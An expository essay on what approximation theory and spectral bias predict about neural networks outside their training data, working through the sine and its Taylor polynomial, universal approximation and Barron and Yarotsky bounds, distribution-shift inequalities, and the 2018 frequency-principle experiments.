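# What spectral bias and approximation theory predict about neural networks beyond their training data

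## Why fitting the training data does not settle what a network does elsewhere

Approximation theory concerns which functions a network of a given size can represent, and how closely. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the smooth, slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Both have consequences for inputs unlike the training data. These consequences matter because the inputs a trained network receives in use rarely follow the pattern of the training examples exactly.

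### Networks and how training adjusts them

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The input is itself a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or a single measurement x), and it passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. Two common choices are ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 on the left and 1 on the right. With one layer of h units and a single input, the whole network is, in roughly the notation of Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*,

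f(x) = α₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + α_h σ(w_h x + b_h),

where σ is the activation function. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next.

Training fits the weights and constants to examples, which are inputs paired with correct outputs. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss L rises fastest as the parameters θ change, takes a small step of size η the opposite way, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and repeats this many thousands of times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about the procedure is hidden, since every weight and gradient can be measured. But the loss includes only the training examples, so it does not measure the network's outputs on any other input.

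### Three ways to leave the training distribution

The target function is the true rule from inputs to outputs behind the examples. The training distribution describes how likely different inputs are to appear in training, and its support is the region where they can appear. Inputs are off-distribution when they are drawn with different probabilities than in training. This covers at least three situations that have little in common mathematically.

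Sometimes new data contains the same kinds of inputs as the training data, but in different proportions. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) describes a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, trained on data in which 90 percent of the cats are indoors and 90 percent of the dogs are outdoors. If those proportions reversed, a network that relied only on the background would drop from 90 percent correct to 10, even though every new photograph could have appeared in training. Average error weights the error at each input by how often that input occurs, and here only the weights have changed. Predicting the new average therefore requires knowing which inputs the network gets wrong.

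In other cases, each part of the input is familiar but the combination is new. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, train networks on images of small hearts and large squares, then test them on small squares and large hearts. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) has a milder version, in which training includes three of the four combinations of two binary attributes. The output for the missing combination can be calculated from the other three if the attributes' effects add, but it can be anything if they interact. Predicting what a network does with new combinations therefore requires knowing how it combines the parts.

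Finally, an input can lie beyond the trained range, such as a night photograph for a network trained on daylight ones, or a heart larger than any in the training set. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that the training distribution determines the target function only on its own support. Outside that support, the network's accuracy depends on how it extrapolates.

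The distinction also applies to text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests language models on two kinds of variation from the training string A P P L. P A L P puts the same letters in a new order, and A P P Y includes a new letter.

Experiments support treating shifts inside the training data's support separately from shifts outside it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in four ways. One alteration added a colour tint that matched the label in training but later stopped matching it, and another changed how common each class was. Both stayed inside the support. The other two, unseen tints and upside-down images, went outside it. Pre-training on a large separate dataset made networks much more robust to the alterations outside the support but barely helped with those inside it. Averaging all four results into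 one robustness score would have hidden this difference.

Extrapolation here means prediction on inputs outside the support, which strictly speaking includes unseen combinations as well as out-of-range values. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, instead count an input as extrapolation whenever it falls outside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex region containing them). They argue that with more than about 100 input dimensions, practically every new input does. Under that definition, even ordinary test photographs count as extrapolation, so the term no longer distinguishes hard cases from easy ones.

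### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

With a single input number, one can work out by hand what goes wrong beyond the trained range. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine is

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

the polynomial of that degree whose value and first nine derivatives at zero equal those of sin(x). Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use the pair as their central example, with training inputs between −π and π.

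| x | sin(x) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.444 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.90 |
| 3π | 0 | about 796 |

At 2π the five terms, 6.28 − 41.34 + 81.61 − 76.71 + 42.06, sum to 11.90, while the sine is zero. Aguilar and colleagues put the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two functions at 0.0016 inside the training window and about 230 between π and 3π, roughly a hundred thousand times as large.

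They also trained a network on the sine, with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units. Its relative error was 0.3 percent inside the window and 155.9 percent between π and 3π. Scored against the polynomial instead, the same predictions were off by 100.6 percent, so the network had settled on some third continuation that was neither. (An identical network that received sin x and cos x as its inputs fitted the window equally well and stayed at 0.3 percent outside it. Training error gave no hint of the difference.)

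Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably data from the window can distinguish two candidate functions, such as the sine and the polynomial, whose root-mean-square gap there is at most ε. Given n examples whose outputs carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, any procedure for picking the true candidate succeeds, in the worse of the two cases, with probability at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.0016, σ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the limit is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Reaching 95 percent would take more than 40,000 examples. Cross-validation, which holds back part of the training data as a test, is subject to the same limit because the held-back data comes from the same window.

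Without noise, the bound gives no information, because exact data would reveal the gap of 0.0016 and rule out the polynomial. But exact data would not rule out every other function. For example, sin(x) + c·ReLU(x − π) equals sin(x) for every x up to π, so it matches the sine at every possible training input, yet its value at 2π is cπ, where c can be any number. The same construction works for any target function and any bounded window. This gives the general indistinguishability result that infinitely many functions agree on a given training window and disagree by arbitrary amounts outside it. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) calls extrapolation an ill-posed problem for this reason.

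The rival's extra piece is one ordinary unit of a ReLU network. Because that unit outputs zero on all the training data, its weights don't affect the loss. Their gradient is therefore zero, and plain gradient descent leaves them at their initial values.

Assuming that the target is smooth in the ordinary sense does not help, because a smooth bump can replace the ReLU. Assuming that it is holomorphic (has a derivative in the complex numbers) helps somewhat, because exact values on an interval then determine the function everywhere. *Into the danger zone* (2026) shows that functions of this kind can be extrapolated stably, to any accuracy given enough samples, into a box somewhat larger than the training box. In low dimensions, however, a method that keeps the very fast convergence available inside the training region is exponentially unstable outside it, so tiny errors in the data grow enormously.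 The sine and its Taylor polynomial, for example, are both holomorphic, but they differ by 11.9 at 2π.

### Why every forecast needs an inductive bias

An older, blunter argument for a similar conclusion is known as "no free lunch". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only counting. Take functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and suppose the data show f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them give each of the 19 possible values of f(0), so averaged over all the functions that fit, no method of guessing beats chance.

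Aguilar and colleagues point out that the two arguments call for different remedies. Nearly all of those 288 quintillion functions are patternless lookup tables, so the no-free-lunch argument loses its force once we assume that the target is regular. Assuming more regularity of the ordinary sort does not help choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both are already perfectly regular. A few observations past π would distinguish them, but would not help with a patternless table.

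When more than one function fits the training data, the one a learning method produces depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one function rather than another. (The constants inside a network's units are also called biases, but they are unrelated.) The idea goes back at least to 1980, when a report by Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines forever. The method does well between the points, but far from them it predicts energy that rises or falls without limit, however much data it was given.

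No bias is good in general. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product that measures how well its preferences match the target functions that actually occur. Calling the preference "simplicity" does little to specify it, because which functions are simple depends on the language used to describe them. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of preferring low polynomial degree, which is sensible when the target is f(x) = x but disastrous when the target rounds x down to a multiple of ten, even though the second function is just as easy to describe.

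We can see exactly where the bias comes from in a very small model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyse logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single unit that sorts inputs into two classes. Suppose every training input has zero as its third coordinate. Each gradient step is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so the third weight never changes from its initial value. That weight has no effect on inputs whose third coordinate is zero, but it influences the model's output on other inputs. Their theorem generalises this result by showing that the data determine the model's behaviour within the subspace spanned by the training inputs, while the initial weights determine how it extends beyond that subspace. Large networks are far more complicated, but the idle ReLU unit above behaves in the same way.

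### Two theories, and functions as sums of waves

Approximation theory describes what a network can represent. A moderately large network can represent the sine on any bounded interval, but it can also represent the Taylor polynomial or the sine with an extra ReLU piece, so approximation theory does not select among them. Berzal states explicitly that approximation theorems guarantee neither that gradient descent will find the right parameters nor that a network trained on finite data will generalize. The theory of training addresses which of the many fitting functions gradient descent arrives at. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) write in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that networks are expressive enough to fit even random pairings of inputs and outputs perfectly, yet training favours functions that "vary globally without local fluctuations".

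Splitting a function into frequencies makes that last phrase precise. A year of temperature readings from one weather station, drawn as a line, has one broad swell from winter to summer and back, 365 smaller ripples of day and night, and a fast jitter from passing clouds. The line is the sum of these layers. Fourier analysis splits any reasonably well-behaved function on the interval from −π to π in the same way, into a constant plus a sum of waves a_k cos(kx) + b_k sin(kx), where k = 1, 2, 3 and so on is the number of full waves that fit into the interval. Waves with small k have low frequency and change slowly. A sharp jump in the output needs many waves with high k.

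Frequency here means how fast the output changes as the input changes. It does not mean fine detail within an image, though *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes this confusion as widespread. A classifier whose answer flips when a blurry photograph gets very slightly brighter is a high-frequency function, even though the photograph has no fine detail.

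A preference for low frequencies helps predict what a network does between training points, where a smooth curve and a wiggling one can pass through the same examples. It is much less help in distinguishing the sine from its polynomial, because their frequency components are almost identical on the training window. Predicting the network's output at 2π therefore requires some further fact about networks.

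### What counts as a forecast

A forecast here means a prediction made before seeing the off-distribution answers, because people can explain nearly any behaviour afterwards. It may rest on assumptions about the target, provided they are stated. Simon and colleagues ask for much the same from theorists of deep learning, who they say should make falsifiable quantitative predictions and be honest about where their theory stops applying.

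Aguilar and colleagues offer two tools, only one of which can forecast behaviour beyond the training data. It chooses among four candidate descriptions of the input by testing each on a thin strip of labelled points just past the edge of the training window. On data from the sine, it picked the right description in all 300 trials, compared with 244 for cross-validation. It needs those few labels from outside the training window, but it can then forecast behaviour further out. The other tool computes how badly a fitted equation misses in the region of interest. Because it needs the correct values in that region, it can help explain a failure but cannot forecast one.

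A theory succeeds when it correctly predicts a network's failure, such as the tanh network missing the sine at 2π. A prediction that a network will go wrong somewhere outside the training window is very likely to be right for most networks, so a prediction is more useful when it specifies the inputs and the direction or size of the error. Sometimes no prediction is possible. If a ReLU network contains a unit that stayed at zero throughout training, and nobody knows its initial weights, then its contribution at 2π could be anything, and more training data from the same window would not narrow it down.

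## What approximation theorems guarantee and where the guarantees stop

Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, including the sine, to any desired accuracy. The theorems that prove this are among the oldest in the field. In his lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) gives the popular reading as "Neural networks can do anything!!" and adds that this is just as true of decision trees, though people say so less often. The theorems are narrower than the slogan, and most of their limits are clear from their wording.

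### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known version comes from Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. Take any continuous activation function σ that tends to 1 far to the right and to 0 far to the left. Then for every continuous function f on the unit cube [0, 1]^d, and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a number of units h and values for all the weights such that

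|f(x) − (α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_h σ(w_h·x + b_h))| < ε for every x in the cube.

The network is chosen after the function, the region and the tolerance, so its size may depend on all three. Cybenko's theorem sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Hornik (1991) extended the result from the cube to any compact (closed and bounded) region and to any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function. Later versions also cover ReLU, which is unbounded. Sutherland notes that any activation function works if it isn't a polynomial.

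For a single input, the proof can be simple. Sutherland builds a staircase from units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If the target's slope never exceeds M, the thresholds are spaced ε/M apart, and at each one the output jumps to the target's value there. The target can change by at most M × ε/M = ε before the next threshold, so the error never exceeds ε. The sine function has slope at most 1, so 629 units approximate it to within 0.01 everywhere on [−π, π].

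Past π, all 629 units have switched on, so the output stays at about 0.003 however large x gets, while the sine falls to −1 at 3π/2. The theorem would hold equally well for a network with a 630th unit that switches on at x = 4 with a weight of a million.

The theorem also applies to larger intervals, so some network approximates the sine well from −100π to 100π. But building it requires the sine's values across that interval, and examples from [−π, π] don't supply them. No network of Cybenko's type works for the whole line. A finite sum of sigmoidal units approaches a constant as x grows, while the sine keeps returning to 1 and −1, so the network's worst-case error is at least 1, which is no better than always outputting zero.

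Cybenko also considers classification, where the true rule jumps from one class to another. A continuous function cannot jump, so it gets some points near the boundaries wrong. Cybenko proves that a network exists for which the total volume of these points is as small as desired, but adds that the theorem "does not guarantee their location". If new inputs cluster where the errors are, the network can misclassify most of them even when that volume is tiny.

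### Barron's rate for one hidden layer

The theorem gives no useful count of units. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, supplied one by measuring how much the target oscillates. Write the target as a continuous sum of waves, f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω, where f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω, and define

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

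Let C be the total strength of the waves that make up a function, each weighted by its frequency. If C is finite, then for every n there is a network with n sigmoidal units that approximates the function with a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on the ball of radius r.

The proof expresses a function with finite C as an average over infinitely many sigmoidal units, then estimates that average using n units drawn at random from a suitable distribution. The squared error shrinks like 1/n, regardless of the number of inputs.

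For sin(kx), all the strength is at frequency k, so C = k. On [−π, π] the bound is (2πk)²/n, which is about 39.5/n for sin(x). This guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 with 3,948 units. For a wave ten times as fast, the guarantee requires a hundred times as many. Far fewer will do, because Barron gives a sharper bound of (rC/n)² for functions of a single input. Under that bound, 32 units are enough for sin(x) and 315 for the faster wave.

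The result is more impressive with many inputs. For d inputs, the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) has C of at most √d. With 100 inputs and a ball of radius 3, the bound is 3,600/n, so 360,000 units guarantee a typical error of 0.1. Barron compares this with methods such as polynomial and Fourier expansions, which fix their n building blocks in advance and adjust only the coefficients. For some functions with the same C, the squared error of these methods falls no faster than n^(−2/d). With 100 inputs, halving that error takes about a quadrillion (2^50) times as many building blocks, whereas halving Barron's bound takes twice as many units.

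How much this helps in practice depends on how fast C grows with the number of inputs, d. Barron notes that C can often grow exponentially, typically for functions that depend only on the distance from a centre. But the bell-shaped function is an exception, and Barron lists many other functions for which C grows only like √d or d. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a forum post on learning theory, therefore overstates the problem when it dismisses the bound as not yet practical because C grows exponentially. Still, anyone who relies on the bound for a real task has to argue that C grows slowly for the function they want to approximate.

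*Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (2026) extends the idea to deep networks. It weights each frequency by its logarithm, so a frequency of 1,000 counts as about 10. It proves an approximation rate that doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, for ReLU networks that are very deep but only d + 4 units wide. The guarantee still covers only a compact region inside the unit cube.

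Barron's theorem bounds the mean squared error, averaged under a probability distribution on the ball. The bound holds for every such distribution, but the network that achieves it may differ from one distribution to the next. If the distribution changes after training, the theorem guarantees that a good network exists for the new distribution, but not that the trained network is still good.

The bound also holds regardless of how the function continues outside the ball. Many functions on the whole space agree with the target inside the ball, and any of them with a finite C gives a valid bound. Barron leaves open which continuation gives the smallest C. The straight line f(x) = x, for example, has no finite C on the whole real line because its slope never decays to zero. Barron therefore replaces it outside [−r, r] with a curve whose slope tapers to zero, and applies the theorem to that curve.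 The resulting bound holds for the straight line on [−r, r], even though the curve levels off outside that interval.

### Deep networks and the curse of dimensionality

A more traditional measure of smoothness counts derivatives. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, considers all functions on [0, 1]^d that, along with their derivatives up to order s, never exceed 1 in size. A single ReLU architecture can approximate every one of them to within ε, at every point of the cube, with at most

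c ε^(−d/s) (ln(1/ε) + 1)

weights and a depth proportional to ln(1/ε) + 1, where c depends on d and s. Only the values of the weights change from one function to another.

The exponent d/s is the curse of dimensionality. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm and take s = 2 and an error of 0.01, a network needs about 10 weights for one input, 100 for two, and 10 billion for ten. Changing the architecture cannot remove the problem, because Yarotsky proves that any ReLU architecture covering the whole class needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/(2s)) weights, and that if its depth grows only like a power of ln(1/ε), the exponent is again d/s, apart from logarithmic factors. Functions with more derivatives need fewer weights, because the exponent shrinks as s grows. These counts are for the hardest functions in the class, and a particular target may need far fewer weights.

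The construction behind the upper bound divides the cube into a grid, places a Taylor polynomial at each grid point and blends neighbouring polynomials together. Polynomials require multiplication, and a ReLU network has no multiplication built in. Yarotsky gets it from squaring, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and gets squaring from a zigzag. Let g rise from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and fall back to 0 on the second half. Applying g to its own output s times gives a function g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth, and

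x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

equals the chain of 2^m straight segments that joins points on the curve x². Its largest error is 2^(−2m−2). With m = 10, ten repeats of one small block give 1,024 segments and an error of about 0.00000024. This is the great advantage of depth, because a single hidden layer needs roughly one unit for every segment.

Outside the unit interval, this network outputs x instead of x². Yarotsky defines g as 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for every x below 0 or above 1, so all the zigzag terms vanish there and only the leading x remains. At x = 10 the network outputs 10 where the target is 100, and at x = −1 it outputs −1 where the target is 1. The same network squares numbers to six decimal places inside the interval and meets every condition of the theorem.

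### The error of straight segments

Any ReLU network with a single input computes a chain of straight segments. One can work out exactly how closely such a chain can follow a curve. Suppose the target has constant second derivative f″ > 0 on an interval of width h that starts at a, and join the two ends of the curve with a straight line. The gap between line and curve is zero at both ends, and its second derivative is −f″, so it must equal

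(f″/2)(x − a)(a + h − x).

If a curve has a constant positive second derivative f″, the straight line joining its endpoints on an interval of width h lies above it, and the gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is f″h²/8. Lowering the line by half that gap leaves the curve f″h²/16 above the line at the ends and f″h²/16 below it in the middle. No other straight line has a smaller maximum error on that interval. The error is zero only if the target doesn't bend, and reducing it a hundredfold takes ten times as many segments. With d inputs, an error of ε requires flat cells about √ε wide along every axis, so their number grows like ε^(−d/2), which agrees with Yarotsky's exponent for s = 2.

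Trained networks do worse than the best possible approximation. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks of eight different widths on x², three times each, and compared each network's largest error with the minimum possible for the number of segments it used. All 24 errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times that minimum, f″h²/16, and 23 were also above f″h²/8. In one example, a network with ten units had a largest error of 0.270 on the interval from −1 to 4. Ten units in one hidden layer can produce eleven segments, and eleven equal segments could have reduced the largest error to 0.026.

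A second experiment by Rocha and colleagues separates the number of segments from their placement. They trained networks of twelve units to fit x² on [−3, 3], using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced examples. The number of bends in use hardly changed (10, 10, 11 and 12), yet the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. More data mostly improved where the networks placed their bends. Since the examples all came from [−3, 3], they gave no information about where to place bends outside that interval.

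### Existence, learning and worst-case error

The gap between the floor and the trained networks is a small instance of the general gap between expressive power and learnability. *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), in the online Notebooks, lists eight possible statements about a class of models and a target function. The first is that the class contains the target exactly, and the second is universal approximation. Further down are the statements that the best fit to a finite sample converges to the target as the data grow, and then that some tractable algorithm finds a fit that converges. Only the last statement concerns gradient descent. The theorems of Cybenko, Hornik, Barron and Yarotsky are near the top of this list, far from claims about what a trained network will do, which belong at the bottom.

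Finding the accurate network that an approximation theorem guarantees can be hard. Sutherland notes that finding the weights that minimise squared error is NP-hard in general even for a single ReLU unit, so no efficient method handles every case unless P equals NP. Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks in time polynomial in the number of inputs. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points to fractal-like functions that deep networks can express far more efficiently than shallow ones, but that training does not find in practice. These results concern worst cases, and gradient descent succeeds on many useful targets. Knowing which ones requires a theory of training, including the order in which a network learns the parts of a function.

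There is also a gap between average and worst-case error, and it is the more important one when inputs change. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 points of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much, and it occurred well inside the region the training points covered.

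Their main theorem shows that this isn't a defect of one training run. Suppose all that is known about the target is that some ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and no weight larger than c computes it. Any method that recovers every such target to within 1/1024 at every point of the unit cube needs at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

examples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, that comes to about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem covers every conceivable algorithm, including those that choose each new example in light of the previous ones, and it assumes that the examples contain no noise.

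One can read the bound as a count of the places where a small network could put a narrow spike while outputting zero everywhere else. A spike of height ε can be as narrow as about ε/S, where S is the steepest slope the network can produce, so roughly (S/ε)^d separate spikes fit into the cube. A method has to sample a spot to detect a spike there. S grows exponentially with depth, so deeper networks are harder to recover.

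A small average error is much easier to guarantee than a small error at every point, because a spike that occupies 1/10^100 of the cube has no noticeable effect on the average. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* shows that with N examples and a suitable number of units, the mean squared error is at most of order C·√((d/N) log N). For 15 inputs and a million examples, the factor multiplying C is about 0.014. This result is for the network that best fits the data, and finding that network is still difficult.

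Real targets probably contain few such spikes, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. It applies when nothing is known about the target except the architecture. Berner and colleagues point out that m examples exactly determine a polynomial of degree less than m in one variable, at every point, and that similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few terms. Stronger assumptions about the target can therefore make worst-case guarantees possible with a feasible number of examples. Without such assumptions, a low average error on held-out data does not guarantee a low error on any particular input, even one from the middle of the training region.

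### What a change of distribution can do to the average

An average error does carry over to a new distribution if the new distribution isn't too different. Let p(x) be the probability density of inputs in training, q(x) the new density, and ℓ(x) ≥ 0 the network's error at x. Then

new error = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx ≤ W · ∫ ℓ(x) p(x) dx,

where W is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). In words, the average error rises by at most the factor by which the new distribution favours any input. The integral on the right is the error on fresh inputs from the training distribution, which can be larger than the error on the training examples themselves.

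The bound can be exact, as the photographs of cats and dogs show. When the proportions reverse, the unusual backgrounds go from 10 percent of photographs to 90 percent, so W = 9. For the classifier that relies only on the background, the bound is 9 × 10 = 90 percent, which is its actual new error. If a classifier's errors were equally common on all four kinds of photograph, its error would not change, but the bound would still be nine times that error, because it has to hold even when all the errors fall on the photographs that become more common.

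For the network of Berner and colleagues, whose training points were uniform on [0, 1], the inequality limits the average error to 0.028 if the new inputs are nowhere more than ten times as dense as the training distribution. The average error could reach the worst-case 0.19 only if the new inputs were nearly seventy times as dense where the network's error is largest.

The bound weakens quickly as inputs become rare in training. Suppose one training photograph in 1,000 shows a night scene and half of the new ones do. Then W = 500, and if the training-distribution error is 0.1 percent, the bound allows an error of up to 50 percent on the new photographs. With one night scene per million training photographs, W is 500,000 and the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it gives no information. With none, the ratio's denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. The same is true in general outside the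 support of the training distribution, where p(x) = 0. The training-distribution error does not depend on the network's outputs there, so no multiple of it can bound the error on those inputs.

If a fraction a of the new inputs fall outside the support, and the error at any one input is at most 1 (as with right-or-wrong answers), those inputs add at most a to the average error. The rest add at most W times the training-distribution error, with W now taken over the support alone. If the error has no upper limit, as with squared error on the sine, the average can be arbitrarily large even when only one input in a thousand falls outside the support.

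W can be infinite even when the training and new inputs have the same support. Suppose training inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 1, and new inputs follow the same curve centred at 1. Every value is possible under both, but the ratio of the new density to the training density is e^(x − 1/2), which is about 12 at x = 3, 245 at x = 6, and grows without limit. The inequality therefore gives no finite bound even for this mild shift, and getting one requires a further assumption about how fast the error can grow in the tail.

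### Extrapolation with a guarantee

One classical line of work gives guarantees outside the region where the data lie. In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) study how accurately one can predict a function at some x > 1 from its values at evenly spaced points on [−1, 1], when each value is off by at most ε.

They assume that the function is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point, and that it extends to complex inputs inside a particular ellipse around the interval. The ellipse has its foci at −1 and 1, and the lengths of its two half-axes add up to a number ρ > 1. Inside it the function must never exceed some known size Q. A larger ρ means a smoother function. The ellipse crosses the real line at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, and the guarantee ends at that point, because the function could become infinite there. For any x short of it,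 let

r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α = −log r / log ρ.

Given enough sample points, the method's error at x is at most a slowly varying factor times Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α. The exponent α is 1 at the edge of the data, where the prediction is about as accurate as the measurements, and falls to 0 at the ellipse's boundary.

With ρ = 3, Q = 1 and measurements accurate to one part in a million, the guarantee extends to x = 1.667. At x = 1.25, √(x² − 1) = 0.75, so r = 2/3 and α = 0.405/1.099, about 0.37. The error is about (10^−6)^0.37 ≈ 0.006 up to constants, or 0.018 with the factor 1/(1 − r) = 3.

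| x | α | ε^α | ε^α/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000015 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.4 |

At x = 1.25, an eighth of the interval's width past its end, the approximation has lost two thirds of its correct decimal places. Gaining one more decimal place there requires measurements about 500 times as accurate.

The method fits a polynomial by least squares, and the main difficulty is choosing its degree M. At x = 1.25, the part of the function that a polynomial of degree M leaves out is about (2/3)^M, while the polynomial amplifies the noise to about 2^M · ε. At degree 5 these are 0.13 and 0.00003, so the polynomial is too simple. At degree 30 they are 0.000005 and 1,074, so the error is almost entirely amplified noise. Degree 12 gives 0.008 and 0.004, which is close to the best balance. The theorem also requires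 about 630 evenly spaced samples to keep the fit stable. More samples do not improve the result when the noise is worst-case, as it is here, but they do help if the noise is random and averages out.

No other method can do substantially better. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that never exceeds ε on [−1, 1] but grows beyond 1 at the same rate as their error bound. Measurements with errors of size ε cannot distinguish this function from zero, so any method, including a neural network, must be wrong by a comparable amount on either the function or zero. The same argument applies to the sine and its competing functions, except that here the competing functions can diverge only at a limited rate.

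This limit depends on the assumption that the function is analytic in an ellipse of known size, with a known ceiling Q. The assumption excludes the sine with an extra ReLU piece, because a function with a corner is not analytic. Data from [−1, 1] cannot confirm the assumption, so it has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as a physical law whose solutions are known to be smooth.

Even for a perfectly smooth target, the guarantee may not extend far beyond the data. The sine is analytic everywhere, so any ρ is allowed, but its values grow exponentially at complex inputs, and Q grows with them. With the window [−π, π] rescaled to [−1, 1] and noise of one part in a million, the best choice of ρ gives an error bound of about 0.005 at 5π/4, ignoring constant factors. At 2π the bound is about 10, although the sine stays between −1 and 1. These figures are for a polynomial whose degree is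 chosen using ρ and Q. The upper bound does not apply to a ReLU network, even when the target meets every condition, because the network is not analytic and gradient descent does not limit its values beyond the data.

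## Why networks learn smooth patterns first

Most standard networks can take hundreds of times as many training steps to learn the rapidly varying parts of a target as the slowly varying parts. Two groups found this independently in 2018. Rahaman and colleagues called it spectral bias, and Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*.

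### The 2018 experiments

Rahaman and colleagues added up ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, the slowest with 5 full waves and the fastest with 50. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points of the sum, and split the network's output into frequencies every 100 training steps. The wave with frequency 5 appeared first, then 10, and so on upwards. To check that the strength of the waves did not explain this order, they repeated the run with the fastest wave ten times as strong as the slowest, and the order stayed the same.

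In one experiment, researchers nudged the parameters of a trained network in random directions. The high-frequency waves in its output broke down under much smaller nudges than the low-frequency ones. A high-frequency wave needs many units with precisely matched weights, so only a small share of all parameter settings produces one.

Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network on 600 points between −10 and 10 from the function sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 so that it moves in steps. Here too the fastest of the three waves was the strongest, but the network learned it after the other two. They saw the same order with ReLU units, with both plain gradient descent and Adam (a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter), and in networks from one to tens of layers deep.

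Images have too many pixels for a direct Fourier analysis. Even with only ten brightness levels per pixel, a grid covering all possible 784-pixel images would have 10^784 points. Xu and colleagues therefore reduced each image to one number, its position along the direction in which the training images vary most, and treated the label as a function of that number. Networks learned the low frequencies of this function first on both MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. This result covers only that one direction.

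A follow-up, *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), examined all directions at once. It replaced each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of images with similar pixel values. This average is the low-frequency part of the target, and the difference between the original label and the average is the high-frequency part. The error fell much faster on the low-frequency part than on the high-frequency part, including in VGG16, a standard image network far larger than those in the first experiments.

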